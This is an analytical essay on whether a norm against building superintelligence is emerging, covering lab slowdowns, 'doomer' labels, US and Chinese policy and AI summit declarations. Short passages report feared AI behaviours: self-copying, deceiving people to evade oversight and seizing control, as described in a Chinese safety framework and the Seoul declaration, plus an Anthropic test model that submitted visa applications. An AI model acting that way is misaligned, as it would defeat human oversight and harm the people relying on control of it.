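In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. On 30 November, it announced that it would postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

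Freedom Bunker reports that Google did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So the delays did set OpenAI and Anthropic back somewhat, and at least one large competitor either took advantage of them or ignored them.

Prudence seems to explain this restraint better than a norm does. Both companies have said that better safeguards would let them resume. Neither suggested that it might lack the right to continue once it had them.

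Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is what we would expect from a company that thinks waiting is sensible but can't wait long unless others do too.

### Are they only serving themselves?

Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the regulatory capture charge after the November announcement. He argued that rules meant for laboratories with large legal teams let established companies write the rules and then shut everyone else out. Alberto reports that some people saw the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

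Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Amodei can't say the same, since he still owns part of the company. But Anthropic announced its training delay 12 days after pricing its shares, too late to help sell them. Amodei also opposes two things that a company trying to capture its regulator would probably want: a federal law that blocks stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

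Le Pogam's point about newcomers is harder to answer, because fixed legal costs burden small companies more, whatever their larger rivals intended. There is also some reason to doubt how much the companies have conceded. Thezvi writes that outside evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies still want to protect their intellectual property.

Even a cynical call for restraint can have consequences, as the superpowers' disarmament talks did in Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo. If Amodei and Altman are asking for a slower pace to improve their reputations, they must believe that someone whose opinion they care about dislikes recklessness.

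### A first stage, or a better reputation?

Calls for a slower pace could be the first stage of a norm against the goal. Objections to nuclear fallout were narrower than objections to nuclear weapons, but they helped the wider taboo develop. Amodei now describes full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, as "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". His statement has the form of a norm because it sets a standard for every AI company, including his own. Calls for a slower pace can also encourage people who want much stronger restrictions. On the evening of the November announcement, Representative Greg Casar replied that superintelligence needed a ban and that he and Sanders had a bill for one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

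The same calls could make the goal more respectable, because they come with a promise to reach it carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that competitors will copy the practice, and they may well do so. But a reputation for caution also attracts the people who build the models. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's work on safety.

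The evidence so far better fits the view that people inside the companies see the goal as only dangerous. Amodei gives three reasons for thinking a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Only the first depends on rivals, so he would probably continue, at a slower pace, even if every rival verifiably stopped. Thezvi has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but the reason would be the danger.

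The view that people inside the companies see the goal as wrong would be more plausible if researchers started to refuse jobs even at companies they considered careful, because care would then no longer be enough to make the work acceptable to them. Coxon left Anthropic after four months even though he thought its safety efforts were sincere, but Hubinger, Marks and Benton stayed while agreeing with much of what he said.

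## Are advocates of restraint being stigmatised instead?

Amodei's call for a slower pace did not put investors off, but within days hostile commentators were calling him a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. People who want AI slowed are also called "decels", short for decelerationists. If these words discredit their targets, a stigma may be forming against restraint instead of against the pursuit of superintelligence.

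### How "doomer" and "decel" spread

"Doomer" began as internet slang for pessimists about problems such as overpopulation and climate change. "Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos introduced e/acc in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its founders believed that life should spread and use ever more energy, so they saw anyone slowing AI as an obstacle to life. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White says they dismissed critics as "doomers" or "decels".

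The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a moral argument against slowing AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). The manifesto uses neither word, but it names "deceleration" as an enemy and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. Andreessen reasoned that AI will save lives, so slowing it causes preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, rushing AI would be a form of murder if the AI killed people, so his conclusion depends on the size of that risk, which he does not estimate. He also wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with an accusation of murder. A critic at 404 Media expected to be called a "decel" for pointing out that Andreessen was attacking a straw man.

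David Sacks, another investor, brought this language into government as Trump's AI adviser, a post he left in spring 2026. In May 2025 he complained that Amodei turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines, and said he suspected "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That August he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no single model had improved itself and left the others behind. In October he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the California transparency law Anthropic had supported spared start-ups by exempting firms with annual revenue below $500 million.

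In January 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed "very well-respected people" for spreading a "doomer narrative", but conceded that doomers also say many sensible things (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*). He called the intentions of companies that ask for regulation "deeply conflicted" (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). By September he was less conciliatory, putting the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suggesting that AI leaders who warned of one had "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Two days later he called such predictions "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

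Critics accuse advocates of restraint both of being irrational doomers and of calculating to achieve regulatory capture, two charges that do not fit together well. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile commentary, deals with this by dividing doomers into true believers and a corporate camp led by Amodei. The word "doomer" now covers both people who want AI development halted and the head of a company that is developing AI.

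### Three responses to a stigma

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies Goffman's ideas to states and distinguishes three ways of responding to a stigma. One is to recognise the stigma. After the Second World War, West Germany eventually accepted the judgement of the countries that condemned it and worked to regain their respect.

A state can also reject a stigma by accepting the standard but denying that it has fallen short. In 2000, fourteen European Union governments froze bilateral contacts with Austria after a far-right party joined its government. Leaders skipped the usual group photograph at a summit because some did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor. Austria insisted that it shared Europe's values, and the fourteen backed down after seven months.

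The last response is counter-stigmatisation, in which a state treats the stigma as a source of pride, as Cuba did with American hostility. If this works, the accuser looks like the offender.

E/acc fits counter-stigmatisation best. Its followers put "e/acc" in their social media profiles as a badge, and Andreessen argued that the people urging caution were the ones causing deaths. Sacks is closer to rejection. He told CBS News in September 2026, "If you can't control it, then don't do it," so he accepts control as a condition for building AI, but he thinks the risks can be managed and wants development to continue.

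Sacks also applied that standard to Amodei. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks said it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. A campaigner for a ban could say the same thing, but Sacks wanted someone more confident to take over.

People accused of being doomers have the same three options.

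| Response | Accused of building something dangerous | Accused of being a doomer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Amodei agrees that the pace is dangerous and delays training | Executives tone down their fears "to sound sensible", if Coxon is right |
| Rejection | Sacks says the risks can be managed | Amodei says he is not a doomer |
| Counter-stigmatisation | Andreessen says that slowing AI costs lives | Liron Shapira, who expects disaster, calls his online show "Doom Debates" |

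In July 2025, fourteen months before he asked the whole industry to slow down, Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that being called a doomer who wanted to slow things down made him very angry. He felt he understood the harm delay can do, because his father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later. His anger is good evidence that the word hurt, because he could have ignored it.

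Counter-stigmatisation can only happen if someone has already tried to impose a stigma. Some accelerationists believe this happened to them. The New Atlantis presents their movement as a correction to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claims that effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about extinction from AI, dominates the AI laboratories. If he is right, some builders may have felt their own colleagues disapproved of them. But rich and well-connected people also have reason to present themselves as rebels, and any disapproval evidently did not stop investors from funding them.

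### Subpoenas and super PACs

Adler-Nissen counts a label as a full stigma only if its target also loses status and suffers discrimination. The harm to advocates of restraint is clearest in two disputes that began in 2025.

That October, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profit organisations that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Encode, which had campaigned for the California transparency law. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

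Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different reason for the subpoenas. Musk was suing to stop the company's restructuring, Encode had filed a brief supporting him, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed it. Encode and another recipient, the Midas Project, said Musk had not funded them. Kwon had some reason to ask, since Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. But messages with legislators about a state law seem to have little to do with who paid for a court brief.

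The subpoenas burdened small organisations. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group afterwards. The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Most of the dispute was about OpenAI's corporate structure, so it is better evidence of the harm that can come from opposing a powerful company than of a stigma against wanting superintelligence stopped.

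Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws that would weaken the United States against China. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. By February 2026 it had spent about $1.1 million on advertising against him.

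The advertisements attacked Bores over immigration enforcement. He had worked for Palantir, which sells software to the US immigration agency, and he says he left because of that work. If the super PAC's strategists had thought that Democratic voters in New York looked down on "doomers", they could have called him one. They apparently expected his record on AI to help him. Bores thought so too, and said he forwarded the group's threats to his constituents. In Adler-Nissen's terms, he was counter-stigmatising by presenting the industry's hostility as a point in his favour.

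In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. The AI industry spends heavily on both sides, so supporting regulation is contested but hardly disreputable.

Violence could damage the cause more than either lawsuits or advertisements. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had told journalists he believed AI would probably end the human race. Abrams argues that apocalyptic language may be making such attacks more likely, and criticises executives such as Altman and Musk for using it. The disgust that Miller expected to spread through the AI industry could also spread from one attacker to thousands of peaceful campaigners, though there is little sign of this so far.

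### "Oligarchs" and "machine gods"

Builders of AI attract insults too. In October 2025, Bernie Sanders published a Senate report on AI and jobs titled *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. Calling someone an "AI oligarch" accuses them of having too much political power because of their wealth. A billionaire who made warehouse robots could fit that description as well as one building a superintelligence. Campaigners against data centres use similar language about companies that raise local electricity bills. These insults may make AI executives less popular, but they would still apply if every company gave up on superintelligence.

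Sankar came closer to stigmatising the goal itself, because he treated fearing superintelligence and trying to build it as parts of one religion. In an interview in September 2026 he called the belief that AI will destroy humanity a "doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He then contrasted using AI for American jobs and prosperity with trying "to create a machine god", which he described as the obsession of the same people.

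Sacks has said something similar about one kind of superintelligence. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". Neither man wants AI development to slow down. But ridicule of "doomers" could also discredit the pursuit of superintelligence if the public comes to see that pursuit as a cult's project and prefers companies that sell useful software.

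### Did the labels lose force in 2026?

By September 2026, "doomer" no longer described a fringe. Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call to control the pace, and Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* applied the word to people who ran some of the most valuable companies in the world. In October, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) treated "AI doomerism" as an ordinary term for one side of a debate.

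Politicians also moved towards positions that the label "doomer" was supposed to discredit, apparently undeterred by it. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In the House, a Democrat and a Republican had proposed giving the Homeland Security secretary power to shut down AI products. Abdul El-Sayed called for a pause in frontier development a few weeks before Michigan elected him to the Senate.

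Sacks changed his emphasis after the elections. On a podcast released on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would use the approval of AI models to build a "surveillance and censorship state". He may have judged that voters who feared AI would respond better to a warning about censorship than to being told they were panicking. But one podcast is weak evidence for this, and he had long disliked regulation for other reasons.

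The word itself may still embarrass people. Coxon's claim that executives soften their language suggests that they find it embarrassing to sound too frightened, even though many people in their industry are frightened. A politician can ask for the power to block dangerous models without saying that he expects to die. So the labels may have lost most of their influence on policy while still affecting how people talk.

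### What do attacks on critics show?

The $1 million spent attacking an opponent suggests that the critics of restraint were worried, since people seldom spend that much against someone they expect to lose. The timing of the attacks in September 2026 also suggests this, because the critics could have ignored the call for a slower pace if nobody had taken it seriously. Amodei published his essay on the 12th. Sacks criticised him on the 14th, Sankar followed by the 16th, and Huang spoke out on the 21st and 23rd.

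But their worry was mainly about regulation. Huang had said in January that doomer messages lead to policy, "and that policy may affect the industry in some way". An industry that expects new rules has a reason to attack its critics whether or not anyone thinks its work is shameful. The earliest insults also cannot have been a response to public disapproval, since e/acc appeared six months before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the field had an opinion about superintelligence.

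The claim that advocating restraint now damages people's standing would be more convincing if advocates were losing jobs, funding or elections because of it. Amodei led the largest public share sale on record two months after asking for a slowdown, and many recruits chose Anthropic for its caution. The clearest losses fell on small non-profits, which had the least money to defend themselves. An advocate who runs a trillion-dollar company can ignore being called a "doomer" far more easily than one who cannot get insurance. This is consistent with Adler-Nissen's view that a state's resources affect how it can respond to a stigma.

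## How do the United States and China speak about advanced AI?

Governments have more power over the builders of superintelligence than any commentator does, because they can ban or fund the work. The United States and China matter most, since a norm against pursuing superintelligence could hardly work without both. American officials usually talk about dominating AI, while Chinese officials talk about sharing it and keeping it under human control. From their speeches alone, one might conclude that a stigma is forming in China but not in the United States.

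That conclusion would be premature, partly because officials and journalists often treat three different aims as one. A government may want its country to lead in AI, for instance by having the best chips or the most customers. It may want someone to build a superintelligence. Or it may claim that a lead in AI entitles it to power over other countries. Canada could try to lead the world in AI for mining without having either of the other aims.

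### "Dominance" in American policy

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order's title, as cited by the House Science Committee (2026), refers to American "leadership" instead, so he seems to have treated the two words as synonyms.

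Vice President JD Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety, and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He invited other countries to use American technology and warned them against tightening the rules on American companies. Vance was mocking caution much as accelerationists mock "doomers", and his audience included the governments most likely to ask for caution.

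The administration's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump wrote that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. One of three orders Trump issued with the plan set up a programme to export complete American AI systems, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). In practice, then, much of this "dominance" meant market share. The plan also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of the most advanced models for threats to national security.

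In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. His order described the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the atomic bomb. But the mission is intended to produce scientific discoveries in fields such as energy and materials.

None of these documents makes superintelligence a goal of the US government. Altman and Zuckerberg had both made it a goal of their companies by the time the Action Plan came out.

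### The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan group that advises Congress, recommended that the government pursue something close to superintelligence. It proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

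The commission defined AGI as a system that would match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". Most writers would call such a system a superintelligence, so the commission was in effect proposing a state programme to build one.

The proposal did not become policy, and Congress does not appear to have funded such a programme. The Genesis Mission borrowed the comparison with the Manhattan Project but not the proposal's goal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American Manhattan Project would alarm rivals, who might sabotage it to keep the United States from gaining such an advantage. Wang was running Meta's superintelligence work a few months later, so he evidently objected to a government race and not to the technology.

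One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, though Rendall and colleagues found little sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but the commissioners made theirs the first recommendation in a published report and do not seem to have expected it to embarrass anyone.

### What China has asked for

Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The day before, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so China had an obvious interest in these principles.

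The Chinese initiative includes an equal right to develop AI, which is almost the opposite of a norm against pursuing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also guarantees a right, to peaceful nuclear energy, but pairs it with a prohibition. The Chinese initiative has no list of systems that nobody may build.

Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American plan. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. The Chinese plan covers computing infrastructure, shared data, training for developing countries and common safety standards. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such an organisation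 could spread Chinese technology as well as safety rules, just as the American export programme is meant to spread American technology.

Chinese officials have been more explicit than the Trump administration about the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and "attempting to seize control from humans". A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, not law, but it treats loss of control as a technical risk, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the danger.

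When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he similarly said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If Rendall and colleagues are right about how hard a superintelligence would be to control, this principle may rule out building one, though none of these Chinese documents draws that conclusion.

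### What China is building

China's industrial policy is much more ambitious than its governance language might suggest. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets for leadership and use without ever building a superintelligence.

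The Chinese state's aims are harder to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include today's chatbots. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, in the same sentence, to its risks. Translating the term as "AGI" makes the Politburo's aims sound much closer to OpenAI's.

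Chinese companies are clearer about their goals. DeepSeek says it wants to "unravel the mystery of AGI", and superintelligence is the ultimate goal of Alibaba's roadmap. Chinese regulators are willing to restrict AI firms, having made them register chatbots before offering them to the public and forbidden some kinds of content, but they are not known to have objected to either company's goal. Beijing's silence is therefore stronger evidence that officials do not disapprove than silence from Washington would be, because an American administration that dislikes regulation might leave a company alone even if it disapproved.

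### Two names for one dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the meeting for putting AI in a more pragmatic framework, while a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima said the agreement "revealed the fierce competition" between the two countries.

After the leaders' Washington summit in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. It also claimed that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports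 that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the name, said Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected its wording. The spokesperson did not promise to use the term, and in November the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still referred to "artificial intelligence".

Neither name shows that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. The American name follows from the renaming policy, which covers all AI. The agenda is more informative. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both countries could adopt all of these safeguards while continuing to build advanced AI.

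Each side has also suggested that the other wanted to talk because it was losing. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, Asia Times reported. After the summit, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. In the same remarks, quoted by Al Bayan, he said both that he and Xi had discussed the subject at length and that they had not spent much time on it. He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

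The Shenzhen meeting had a more definite result. Bessent reported that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, though in the same sentence he narrowed this to "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The narrower promise would not rule out autonomous weapons in a skirmish. The promise extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

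Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's access to advanced chips that Chinese companies had been able to rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The two governments were cooperating on accidents and military control while competing for the lead, much as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963 while continuing to build missiles.

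### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At home, Trump's approach became somewhat more cautious during 2026, though his measures remained voluntary. In June he signed an order asking for about a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry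 Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing, so two companies could meet it with very different audits. The accord also sets no limit on what companies may build. Despite its title, it concerns frontier models in general, and a company could announce superintelligence as its goal without breaking it. Microsoft, which has announced that goal, is not among the six signatories.

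Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in the technology (iDNES.cz, 2026). Its leaders sounded more like regulators, warning companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

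The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, to 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The advisers will examine cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity, other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg.

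On 3 December, members of the Force met the accord's signatories and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
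| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (the companies "will aim to") |

The accord's dates make it easier to check, since the public can find out in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But an auditor could only report whether the controls work, and nobody has asked one to judge whether the company should pursue its goal.

### Leadership, superintelligence and power over others

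The documents look less alike when the three aims are separated.

| Document | Leadership in AI | Building superintelligence | Power over other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese development plan, 2017 | Yes, by 2030 | No | Not claimed |
| Chinese governance initiative, 2023 | Not claimed; equal rights for all | No | Rejected |
| US commission's proposal, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in effect | Not claimed |
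| US "dominance" order, January 2025 | Yes | No | Not claimed |
| US Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | No | Suggested by "unchallenged" |
| Chinese Action Plan, July 2025 | Not claimed | No | Rejected |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Yes | No | Not claimed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Not claimed in its commitments | No | Not claimed |

Both governments want to lead in AI, but neither has adopted superintelligence as a national goal. Only the commission came close, and its advice was not followed. The strongest evidence of open pursuit therefore still comes from companies, though both states have policies meant to help those companies win.

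The two countries' texts differ most in the last column. Trump's "unchallenged" implies that other countries should not be able to match American technology. He defends this as necessary for national security, which is a weaker claim than a right to rule other countries, but a government in Beijing or Brussels may not be very reassured by the distinction. Chinese officials oppose any country holding such a position. If the Chinese documents show a stigma developing, it is against monopolizing superintelligence, and a country could avoid it by sharing the technology.

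### Different norms or different positions?

A country that is behind in a race has reason to ask for equal access and common rules, which the leading country has reason to refuse. The Soviet proposals to ban the use of nuclear weapons fit this pattern, as does the timing of China's initiative. This explanation implies that Xi and Trump would take each other's positions on AI if China were ahead.

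Which country is ahead does not fully explain how each speaks about AI. The American tone changed because the president changed. In an October 2024 national security memorandum that also aimed to keep the United States ahead, Biden wrote of leading the world towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Three months later Trump was writing about dominance. The American lead had not grown in between, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 persuaded many people that it had shrunk. China's wording has stayed much the same since 2023, even as Chinese commentators began to claim that their country was gaining the advantage.

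Domestic politics probably explains as much of the contrast as the race does. Vance's supporters dislike regulation, and the Chinese Communist Party would worry about any powerful system it did not control, whoever was ahead. The party's worry about control may well be sincere, but it seems easily compatible with Alibaba's ambitions.

Showing that China has a norm against pursuing superintelligence would take different evidence, such as Beijing ordering Alibaba to drop its goal, or refusing to fund a laboratory that shared it, for a reason that would still apply if China were winning the AI race. Nothing like that has happened in public. The Trump administration also has not penalised any of the American companies that name superintelligence as their aim, and their leaders sign accords at the White House, which is closer to an honour than a penalty.

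The two governments do share a narrower standard, that humans should stay in control of AI. Xi has repeated it for three years, and Bessent now says something similar on Trump's behalf. Both governments may have meant little by it at first. But in Tannenwald's account, even cynical disarmament talk constrained the superpowers, and a government that has repeatedly promised human control will have to explain itself if one of its own companies loses control of an AI system.

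## What do summits and the UN red-lines campaign show about governments?

The United States and China both say they want humans to stay in control of AI, and both have endorsed two international declarations on it. At Bletchley Park in 2023, they and 26 other countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. A group about three times as large, again including both countries, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, but that text doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". Counting signatures alone therefore can't measure concordance, which is how widely states agree on a norm in words.

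### Four summits

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also expected "unintended issues of control", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They responded with mild measures, agreeing to share research and develop policies suited to their own circumstances, and encouraging companies to be open about how they would measure dangerous abilities.

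Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. In a statement included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union described how AI might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. They did not promise to forbid companies to cross those thresholds.

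Sixteen companies had made their own commitments the day before. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. The promise she described would still allow a company to build such a model.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement promising an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention catastrophic harm or adopt any thresholds.

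The New Delhi declaration was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Its supporters favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and thought it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Within days, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed it (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

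| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Notable absences | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China, which took part in the talks | "Severe" risks | Yes | None; a plan to identify risk thresholds |
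| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs | United States, United Kingdom | No | No | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers | No | No | None |

Well over a third of UN members supported the New Delhi summit's text, and Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly once a third of states support it. But those supporters agreed that more people should have AI. None of the four texts uses the word "superintelligence", so none of them adds to agreement among governments on whether anyone should build it.

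The change in wording does not show that governments stopped worrying after Seoul. Hosts strongly influence a summit's agenda, and Britain called its summit to discuss safety. France wanted investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. India wanted wider access to AI. A text that has to satisfy 90 governments also tends to leave out whatever some of them dislike.

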